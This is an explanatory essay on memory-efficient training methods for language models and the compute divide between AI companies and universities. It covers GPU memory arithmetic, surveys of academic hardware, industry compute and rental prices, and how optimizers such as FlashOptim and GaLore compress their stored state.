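# Memory-Efficient Training and the Compute Divide in AI Research

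## Why would saving memory open AI research to more people?

Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which has a fixed amount of fast memory. Memory-efficient training methods let people train a model with less of this memory than standard training uses. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers about their hardware and found that the most common GPUs had 24, 48 or 80 gigabytes of memory. The strongest AI models need many times more memory than one of these GPUs has, and only companies with very large GPU clusters train them.

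Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study a model. The compute divide is the gap in compute between large AI companies and everyone else, here mainly universities and other independent researchers. Many developers of memory-efficient methods offer them as a remedy for this divide. They argue that if training needs less memory, people without a data centre can take part again with only a few GPUs.

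### What happens in one training step

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, and current models have billions of them. Parameters start with random values, which make the predictions useless, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the predictions.

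Each training step starts with the forward pass, in which the GPU runs a batch of texts through the model layer by layer and compares the predictions with the tokens that really come next. It stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass needs them. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter moved a little. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters. The usual optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, compute each update from two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state, which must be kept from one step to the next.

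Training a model requires memory for its parameters, activations, gradients and optimizer state. Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOptim*, count 16 bytes per parameter in ordinary training with Adam: four for the parameter, four for its gradient and four for each of the two averages Adam keeps. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs 112 gigabytes, not counting activations. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, assume shorter number formats and count 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

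Activations, by contrast, take up more memory as the amount of text in the batch grows. Hugging Face's *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024), a tutorial from a company that hosts open models, shows this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 16 texts in the batch, memory use peaked at the end of the forward pass, when all the activations had accumulated. With two texts, it peaked during the optimizer's update.

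Running a trained model takes much less memory than training it, because it requires no gradients or optimizer state. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, gives a rule of thumb in its guide *transformer math*: the memory needed is the size of the parameters plus at most a fifth. For the model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, that is up to about 17 gigabytes. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can run this model but has far too little memory to train it in the ordinary way.

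How long training takes is a separate sum. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store fractions). For a model with P parameters and a training text of D tokens, EleutherAI gives the total as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where the forward pass accounts for 2PD and the backward pass for 4PD. Divide C by the number of operations that the hardware really completes per second, and the result is the length of the run. Bytes of memory appear nowhere in the formula.

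The formula also shows how much more computation pre-training takes than fine-tuning, the other main kind of training. Pre-training builds a model from scratch on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set, to teach it a task, a subject or a manner of answering. EleutherAI advises against pre-training on fewer than 200 billion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that many tokens would take 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or some 810 days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that should manage about 120 trillion operations per second. In *LazyTrain*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on about 276,500 worked maths problems, which come to 283 million tokens at a generous 1,024 tokens each. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these would take the same A100 a little over a day.

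Fine-tuning a model takes roughly a seven-hundredth of the arithmetic of pretraining it, but each step needs just as much memory if the researcher updates all the parameters. The case for saving memory rests mostly on this difference.

### The argument for access

Even with memory savings, nobody expects a university group to pre-train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, on a handful of GPUs. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on gaming cards, argues that only large companies can train generalist models and focuses on smaller, specialised ones.

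But much research does not need a frontier pre-training run. Yuan and colleagues argue that the centre of innovation is moving to post-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, behave as intended or work in a specialised field. One machine could do the computation for that, but the obstacle is finding enough memory to hold the whole model, its gradients and its optimizer state during training. In their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that GPU memory, rather than computing speed, is often the main bottleneck in fine-tuning.

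A slow experiment will finish if the researcher waits, but one that needs more memory than the GPU has will fail with an out-of-memory error. Reducing a model's memory use can therefore make an experiment possible when a faster GPU with the same amount of memory would not. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, argues that an optimizer can be valuable because it makes a kind of training feasible. Its example is a memory-saving optimizer that was never meant to beat AdamW at large-scale pre-training.

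Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic labs are the natural place for controlled experiments that test what makes a model work, but that many groups never attempt them because everyone assumes academics can't pre-train models. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its gains to its training objective, but more controlled experiments later showed that the objective had received too much of the credit. Khandelwal and colleagues say this three-year delay led researchers to build on the design too early, when they should still have been exploring others.

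It is harder to establish how many researchers are held back by memory in particular. In the same survey, 70 to 80 percent of respondents used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and only 17 percent pre-trained even models below a billion parameters. That fits the argument for saving memory, since memory is the limiting factor in fine-tuning. It is also consistent with people doing whatever their hardware allows, and they would do something else with more of it. The sample is also small, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

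Developers of memory-saving methods present them as a way to widen access. In *ZeRO-Offload*, Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), most of them at Microsoft, called large-model training "a playing ground for a limited few" and presented their system as opening it to nearly everyone, including data scientists with one GPU. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources*, hoped that a lower threshold would bring in more researchers and benefit academia and society. *QLoRA* (2023) calls its fine-tuning method, which fits a 33-billion-parameter model onto one consumer card, an "equalizing factor" between large corporations and small teams.

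These statements of purpose are not evidence of effect. In October 2026, more than five years after ZeRO-Offload, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still warned that the next generation of models may remain limited to a few well-resourced actors. Models grew a great deal in between, so the warning does not prove that the earlier methods failed, but it does suggest that "nearly everyone" was too much to promise.

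### Where the worry came from

The phrase "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). The worry is slightly older, and the paper quotes a 2019 *New York Times* article that predicted a field of "haves and have-nots". Its contribution was to look for the divide in 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences.

"The De-democratization of AI" takes 2012 as the turning point, when a model trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and specialised hardware suddenly mattered to AI research. The paper uses conferences in other parts of computer science as a comparison to estimate how many AI papers each group of institutions would have published without that shock. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference per year than estimated, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300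 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that compute was the cause. The case for compute rests on an analysis of the papers' wording, which found that big firms focused more on deep learning, the compute-intensive branch of the field. A count of the GPUs that firms and universities had would have been more direct evidence. Ahmed and Wahed also describe two other advantages of the firms, salaries that universities cannot match and large private datasets, which cheaper training would not reduce.

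A few months earlier, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a large group from companies, universities and research institutes, had raised a different concern about the same gap. They argued that if industry has the computing power and academia does not, people without a financial stake lose the ability to scrutinise what AI developers claim about their systems, especially the largest ones.

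One work called on governments to spend more on academic computing, and the other to create a national research cloud. ZeRO-Offload, which appeared in January 2021, three months after Ahmed and Wahed's paper, needed no government action. It reduced what training required of a researcher's existing GPU.

### Three limits

Whether this second remedy can work depends on which of three limits stops a researcher. The memory limit applies when a model and its training data structures don't fit on the available hardware. The time limit applies when a run fits but takes too long. The budget limit applies when a project can't afford enough runs, staff hours and paid services.

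A model can fit in memory and still take too long to train. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to repeat the pre-training of several known models on typical academic hardware, trying up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques for each. No combination made Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model with 6.9 billion parameters, fit on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model did fit on two of these cards, but the run would take 7,157 days, or nearly twenty years. On eight H100s, which are much faster data-centre GPUs, it would take 32 days.

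Khandelwal and colleagues left out methods that alter the training recipe, which rules out most memory-saving optimizers, and systems released since then fit far larger models onto one GPU. But saving memory does not remove any of the 6PD operations, and one common technique adds some. The GPU discards part of the activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. By EleutherAI's formula, this can take up to one extra forward pass, which raises the total from 6PD to as much as 8PD.

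Saving memory doesn't generally make training faster. The one exception comes from using the freed memory for larger batches, which GPUs usually process more efficiently. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, this cut the training time of Pythia models by up to 71 percent in some settings, mostly on cards with little memory or with larger models. But the speedup appeared only with two or more GPUs. Every memory-saving method slowed the Pythia runs on a single GPU, so researchers with only one GPU would not get this benefit.

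The title of their paper reflects the budget limit. The billion-parameter Pythia-1B takes 8 days to train on four H100s, which cost $130,000, or 108 days on two RTX 3090s, which cost $4,000. The cheaper option looks attractive for one run, but a controlled comparison needs at least two, which would take seven months on that machine if nothing went wrong and nobody else in the lab needed it.

### Access to what?

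"Access" can mean being able to train a model or being able to study one that somebody else trained. The developers of memory-efficient methods mostly mean training. *QLoRA* is unusual in also arguing that wider access will allow more independent analysis than leaving language models to corporations that release neither models nor code.

Brundage and colleagues list building open alternatives to commercial systems and testing the commercial systems themselves as separate uses of academic computing power. Testing often takes much less hardware. An outsider can send questions to a company's model over the internet and record the answers with hardly any compute. Having a copy on the researcher's own machine makes testing easier and can reveal problems that remote testing misses, but the machine has to be big enough to run the model. Running a model takes less compute than training it, but Brundage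 and colleagues add that a careful test may require running it very many times.

Some research on a model requires training it. For example, testing whether a little fine-tuning removes a model's safety behaviour requires fine-tuning the model, and saving memory may determine whether a researcher can do that. This works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If the developer keeps the parameters private, the researcher needs the developer's cooperation, however little memory the experiment takes.

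## How much computing do universities have, and how much do AI companies have?

What university researchers can do with a memory-saving method depends on the hardware they have. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of papers from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024, found that authors rarely disclose which GPUs they used, so most of the evidence on academic hardware comes from surveys.

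### What one academic can use

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions over three weeks in April 2024, about 60 percent of them PhD students. They asked what computing one person or project could use, which is usually far less than a whole department owns.

The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Khandelwal and colleagues use one to eight GPUs, for days or at best weeks, as their working definition of academic hardware. Data-centre GPUs were more common than desktop or workstation cards. The most common data-centre GPU was the A100, and only 10 percent of respondents could use H100s, the newest generation at the time. An RTX 3090 cost $1,300 in 2024 and an A100 cost $19,000.

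Most academics can't rent more computing from a cloud provider, since 85 percent of respondents had no budget for it. Buying is usually cheaper for a lab that uses its machines constantly. A computer with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the same computer from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. So academics mostly depend on the computers their institution owns, and they have to queue to use them. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waits of two to three days for GPUs, and another said the waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

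A further 41 percent of respondents could not run a job on more than one node of their cluster. A node is a single computer, usually with up to eight GPUs. To train across several nodes, the computers must exchange data at every step over a very fast network, which many university clusters lack. Researchers limited to one node must fit the whole model and its optimizer state inside it, and one respondent put the resulting ceiling at about seven billion parameters. These researchers face the memory limit daily, and memory-saving methods address it directly.

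Besides fine-tuning and small-scale training, 57 percent used their GPUs to analyse models. Access to computing varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, while a Swiss respondent expected a national machine with 10,000 H100s to open to all the country's universities.

With 50 respondents, these percentages are rough. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points on the 85 percent and 14 points on the 41 percent, and this sample was not random, given how the survey spread. People annoyed by their cluster had more reason to answer, which would make academia look poorer than it is. But people who are well connected online may work at better-equipped universities, which would have the opposite effect. The survey is also more than two years old, but there seems to be little to replace it.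 *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on it to describe the typical academic's hardware.

An older survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), had more respondents and a better way of reaching them. In July 2021, the researchers wrote to the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scientific society for language processing, and received 312 responses, about a quarter of them from industry. Of the 229 respondents who reported how many GPUs they had, 62 percent had fewer than eight. About 57 percent of all respondents said that a lack of compute had kept them from running an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the previous year.

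The GPUs in the survey were very unevenly spread. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, including one with 3,000, and together they had about 86 percent of the roughly 11,200 total.

Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more compute than academia, and they attributed the apparent difference to a few extreme outliers. I don't think this shows that the two are equal, because a few enormous values make the averages so noisy that a statistical test can hardly detect a difference, and researchers at large companies did report more GPUs than academic group leaders. I think the divide is between a small number of very well-equipped teams, most often in large companies, and everyone else, including many people in small companies.

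Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they had the least trouble running their experiments. Whether a researcher has enough computing power depends on what they are trying to do as well as on the hardware they have.

### Who trains the largest models

Neither survey covers who builds the big models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a dataset of 650 notable models, meaning models that were highly cited, historically important or better than anything before them. It counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for models from its time, so the threshold rose as the field grew.

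In the early 2010s, academic labs produced around 65 percent of large-scale models. In the early 2020s they produced around 10 percent, and in 2022 industry-only teams produced about 81 percent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs made 16 on their own and academic institutions made one.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, while others had about the same equipment as academic teams. That fits the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which some industry users had far more computing than most.

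Their third piece of evidence is about what academics choose to work on. They counted terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in such terms within a subfield was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent.

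Rising costs may have pushed academics out, but the correlation would look the same in several other situations. For example, companies might have moved into language research because they saw products in it. That would add industry authors, which lowers the academic-only share, and because companies tend to write about large-scale systems, it would also raise the count of compute terms. Compute terms did grow faster in industry abstracts (33.0 percent) than in academic ones (17.8 percent).

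The academic-only share of papers has a similar weakness as a measure of academic participation. If a professor starts writing papers with a colleague at Google, those papers no longer count as academic-only, although the professor is still in the field. The share can also fall while the number of academic papers rises, if industry output rises faster. The wording of an abstract is only a loose proxy for the hardware used, since "large-scale" may describe the dataset.

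Besiroglu and colleagues name other differences between universities and companies that would matter even if GPUs were free. Companies employ engineers who specialise in running large clusters, while much PhD research is done by one person or a small team. Academic research also covers a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute, and academics are less interested in small improvements to well-explored methods. Besiroglu and colleagues write only that the divide "has coincided with" fewer academic-only teams. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers could, for example, compare universities that suddenly received a large cluster with similar ones that didn't.

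The academic share of notable models has stayed very low since then. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Allen and Taufer report that the same data source listed no academic models for 2024.

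The decline from 10 percent to one in 95 is less exact than it looks, because Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the models that used the most compute, while the Index counts notable models of any size. Both also draw on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute in AI and selects notable models by hand. Its criteria favour models that set records, which are usually expensive, so a modest university model might be left out even if it taught researchers a great deal about training. Recent models may also be missing because they have had little time to collect citations. Stanford HAI itself warns that the list is not a complete count. Still, the list would have to miss a very large number of academic models for universities to be anywhere near parity with companies.

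Academics still write most of the research on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many different tasks, but universities train almost none of the leading ones. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* counted 4,851 papers from academia and 1,425 from industry at the eight conferences it covered. Most of these papers used open models that somebody else had trained, such as Meta's Llama.

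The study's web page, *Chasing Compute*, adds that having more GPUs does not by itself lead to higher research impact. But the study could examine only papers that conferences had accepted, so it would not include experiments that groups abandoned for lack of GPUs.

### The machines on each side

Industry's computing capacity is also growing faster than that of universities. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the large shared computers at more than 50 leading American institutions. It estimates that capacity is growing by about 18 percent a year at universities, 43 percent at national laboratories and 78 percent in industry. If those rates continued, the ratio of industrial to university capacity would grow by about half every year and nearly eightfold in five years.

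These rates are approximate. Shu and colleagues leave out temporary cloud credits and any system that has both fewer than 100 GPUs and a speed below 100 trillion operations per second, so individual workstations are not counted. They also report some systems' speed on a standard scientific computing test and others' speed on the less precise arithmetic used in AI, which makes comparisons between individual machines unreliable.

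The best-equipped universities have bought a lot of hardware. In 2024, 384 H100s were enough for Stanford HAI to rank Harvard among the top academic institutions in the world. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, now has 1,144 GPUs, including those 384 H100s and 424 H200s, according to its *Kempner AI Cluster*. A $500 million gift from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan made the cluster possible.

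Even there, a single researcher can use only a small share of the GPUs. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. The proposed investment would buy a second cluster of about the same size, but the university had not decided how much to spend. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite".

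At Stanford, more than 190 research groups share the 248 H100 GPUs described in *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*, or about 1.3 per group.

The University of Texas at Austin says it has the most AI computing power in academia, with more than 5,000 GPUs (UT Austin News, *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*). But more than 4,000 of these are part of a purchase for Horizon, a supercomputer that the US National Science Foundation is funding for researchers well beyond Texas. The university's generative AI centre has more than 1,000 GPUs reserved for the university's faculty and students, close to Harvard's figure.

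These are the leading universities, and the others are falling further behind. Allen and Taufer report that among American computing departments that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year of data, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Shared national computers have not narrowed this gap much, because researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on them between 2014 and 2023.

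Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists 550,000 GPUs there, about 480 times as many as the Kempner Institute has, and they are newer and faster. That count comes from a September 2026 post by Musk and may be somewhat high, since a company filing in June gave 220,000. SpaceXAI rents out part of the site to other companies, including Google and Anthropic.

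Because companies rent so much computing from one another, the compute each developer uses is a better measure than the size of any data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five companies at the end of 2025, converting each type of chip into the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| Developer | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
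|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because Epoch AI had to infer most of the figures from power capacity, financial filings and other people's estimates. Growth is easiest to trace at OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its electrical capacity over time. Its compute grew roughly seventeenfold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

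Comparing these totals with a university cluster is slightly unfair, because the companies also use their compute to serve hundreds of millions of users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for research and training. The research and training half is still about 760 times the compute of Harvard's Kempner cluster, even counting every GPU there as an H100.

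Training runs have grown with the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models may well have used more, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details needed to check. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive run now costs about ten times what GPT-4 did in 2023, after inflation.

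The figure for Grok 4 is about 60,000 times the 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP calculated earlier for pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. A typical academic's four A100s, at 120 trillion operations per second each, would take about 33,000 years to do that much computation. Harvard's Kempner cluster has a theoretical peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would take just under nine years if the whole machine ran only this job, at peak speed and without a pause. Fitting the model into memory would not shorten either time.

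### Renting became more expensive in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40 percent to $2.35 by March 2026. It attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI products, above all coding agents. Many people had expected older GPUs such as the H100 to become cheap once newer ones arrived, which would have helped universities.

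Availability was as much of a problem as price. In early 2026, providers had no GPUs left to rent without a long commitment. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked were sold out. The firm earns money by arranging such deals, so it has some incentive to report scarcity, but its index draws on more than 100 buyers and sellers.

Later figures are harder to compare because each tracker measures something different. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two mid-October prices for the H100, $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised price. The newest GPUs cost much more to rent. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300.

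Rental prices have not risen for all GPUs. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest GPUs and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The mix of GPUs on offer changes from month to month, which may account for some of these movements.

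Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-6.9B would take 32 days on eight H100s, or 6,144 GPU-hours. That would cost about $10,400 at the low of $1.70 an hour and about $21,700 at October's advertised median. Part of the difference is the discount for signing a one-year contract, which a lab with one month's work could not get.

Few academics were renting in the first place, so most will feel the shortage when they next buy a computer. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers have also raised their prices, partly because of the cost of ordinary memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in new servers, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Offloading, one of the main memory-saving methods, keeps parameters or optimizer state in ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU when needed, so a lab that uses it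 to avoid buying more GPUs has to buy more DDR5.

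## How do cheaper optimizers save memory?

Offloading only moves the optimizer's data, whereas a cheaper optimizer needs fewer bytes. Which bytes it can drop depends on how AdamW uses them.

### What AdamW stores

At each step, AdamW uses the gradient g of a parameter θ to update that parameter's two running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The average m, called the momentum, smooths out the noise between one batch of text and the next. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, it keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step and takes in 10 percent of the new gradient. The average v, often called the variance, tracks how large the gradient usually is. Both start at zero and are too low at first, so AdamW divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t to correct for this. Then it changes the parameter:

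θ ← θ − η(m / (√v + ε) + λθ)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term λθ is weight decay, the W in AdamW, and pulls each parameter slightly towards zero.

Dividing by √v gives every parameter its own step size. If one parameter's gradient is always about 0.001 and another's is always about 1, AdamW moves both by roughly η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, uses the update θ ← θ − ηg, so it would move the second parameter a thousand times as far. SGD saves the memory AdamW uses to store averages. But when Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) used SGD to train a language model with 130 million parameters in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, the model did not learn to predict text reasonably well at any of the learning rates they tried.

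Four of the standard 16 bytes per parameter hold the parameter itself. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes in a two-byte format, usually BF16, but the optimizer keeps a four-byte version of each parameter, the master weight, so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. Between 1 and 2, the numbers BF16 can represent are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart. If a parameter is 1.5 and the update is 0.001, the result rounds back to 1.5, and the same thing happens at the next step. Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues (2026), in *M+Adam*, reproduced this on a toy problem by fitting a matrix stored in BF16. Ordinary updates stalled where the numbers in the matrix were large, because the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size.

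Papers count these bytes differently. A saved checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the gradient. Two-byte parameters and gradients with four-byte averages also total 12 bytes, the figure Yuan and colleagues use for MegaTrain. Many papers on new optimizers assume two bytes for every number and leave out the gradient, which gives 6 bytes for Adam. A "50 percent" saving can therefore mean different amounts of memory in different papers.

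Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reduce the 16 bytes to 7, or to 5 in some cases. The table applies their figures to a model with 7 billion parameters and compares the totals with the memory of the most common academic GPUs, which have 24, 48 or 80 gigabytes.

| Bytes per parameter | AdamW | FlashOptim | FlashOptim with gradient release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 0 |
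| Momentum | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Total for 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 49 GB | 35 GB |
| Smallest of the three cards with enough memory | none | 80 GB | 48 GB |

These totals leave out activations, so a real run needs a good deal more.

### Storing the same numbers in fewer bytes

FlashOptim leaves AdamW's update rule alone and only changes how the optimizer stores its numbers between steps. It splits the master weight θ into a two-byte version θ′, which the forward and backward passes use directly, and a one-byte correction ρ:

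ρ = round( (θ − θ′) / (u/2) × 127 )

Here u is the gap between neighbouring two-byte numbers at θ′. Since θ′ is the nearest two-byte number to θ, the rounding error is at most u/2. The correction is a whole number between −127 and 127, which is enough to record accurately where θ lies in that interval. Before the next update, the optimizer reverses the calculation and recovers θ almost exactly.

For example, take a parameter of 1.501. Its two-byte version is 1.5 and u/2 is about 0.0039, so the error of 0.001 gives a correction of 33. The optimizer recovers 1.501015 from 1.5 and 33. Plain BF16 would have lost the update of 0.001, but this method keeps it, using three bytes instead of four.

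FlashOptim stores the momentum m and the variance v in one byte each. It divides the momentum into groups of 32 values, divides each value by the largest absolute value in its group, and rounds the results to whole numbers between −127 and 127. Most values in a group are much smaller than the largest, so plain rounding would squeeze them into a few steps near zero. Before rounding, FlashOptim therefore applies the function 2x / (1 + |x|), which spreads small values out, so that 0.1 becomes 23 instead of 13. For the variance it takes the square root first, since squared gradients vary even more widely. When Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues left out this treatment of the variance, training a small GPT-2 model diverged, meaning its errors grew instead of shrinking.

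FlashOptim saves two more bytes per parameter by storing the gradient in a two-byte format. Gradient release can remove the stored gradient altogether, because the optimizer updates each parameter as soon as the backward pass has computed its gradient, then frees the memory. LOMO, the method of Lv and colleagues, works the same way. But release doesn't work with gradient accumulation, in which the GPU adds up the gradients from several small batches before making one update. Researchers whose GPUs have little memory often need accumulation to get a reasonable batch size, so some of the people who most need the 5-byte version can't use it.

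Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems three times each with AdamW and FlashOptim. It solved 75.1 percent of a standard set of school maths problems with AdamW and 75.0 percent with FlashOptim, a difference well within the variation between runs. An image model trained from scratch and a GPT-2 model pre-trained on 10 billion tokens also performed about the same with FlashOptim as without it, and updates took no longer. But the GPT-2 model had only 124 million parameters, so the evidence for FlashOptim at realistic sizes comes from fine-tuning. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues warn that other tasks may be more sensitive to short number formats, and their software lets users switch compression off for chosen layers.

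In the Llama test, peak memory fell from 175 to 113 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), which is still more than one 80-gigabyte card holds. Bytes per parameter fell by more than half, but peak memory fell by only 36 percent because much of the remaining memory held activations, which FlashOptim doesn't shrink. Using a smaller batch or recomputing more of the activations would reduce that memory.

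Liang and colleagues try to do without the correction byte. Their M+Adam adds a second kind of update that multiplies the parameter by a factor close to 1. This update grows with the parameter, so rounding doesn't erase it when the parameter is large. They report better results than AdamW with two-byte, one-byte and even half-byte master weights, in models of up to a billion parameters. But M+Adam keeps a third running average per parameter. With two-byte weights, that average cancels the saving on the master weight unless it is stored in one byte or less.

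### Keeping the averages for a smaller matrix

Other methods change what the optimizer stores. A language model's parameters and gradients are held in large matrices. GaLore, a 2024 method, is based on the assumption that most of the important information in a gradient matrix lies along a limited number of directions. It finds them with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break a matrix into components ranked by strength. It then projects the gradient onto those directions, runs Adam on the much smaller result and expands the update back to full size.

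For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, Adam's averages contain 33.6 million numbers. If GaLore keeps 1,024 directions, it stores two 4,096-by-1,024 averages and a projection matrix of the same size. Together these contain 12.6 million numbers, three-eighths as many as Adam's averages.

SVD is slow. Glentis and colleagues timed it at almost two seconds for one matrix of this size on an A40, a data-centre GPU, and a model has hundreds of such matrices. GaLore therefore recomputes the directions only occasionally. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming Momentum* that this is GaLore's main weakness, because the directions go out of date and errors build up in the averages.

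APOLLO (2025) avoids SVD by using a random projection to shrink the gradient. It uses the smaller matrix only to estimate how strongly Adam would have scaled the gradient, then applies that scaling to the full gradient. Its smallest version, APOLLO-Mini, projects the gradient onto a single direction.

LoRA-Pre, the method of Wang and colleagues, updates its directions at every step. It starts from the observation that Adam's momentum update can be written as

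m ← m − (1 − β)(m − g)

The momentum update is one step of gradient descent on the squared distance between the momentum m and the gradient g, so the momentum is a model that learns to predict the gradient. Like any model, it can be compressed. Wang and colleagues replace m with the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and derive formulas that adjust both to each new gradient. The variance must never be negative, so they estimate it by fitting the absolute value of the gradient in the same way and squaring the result.

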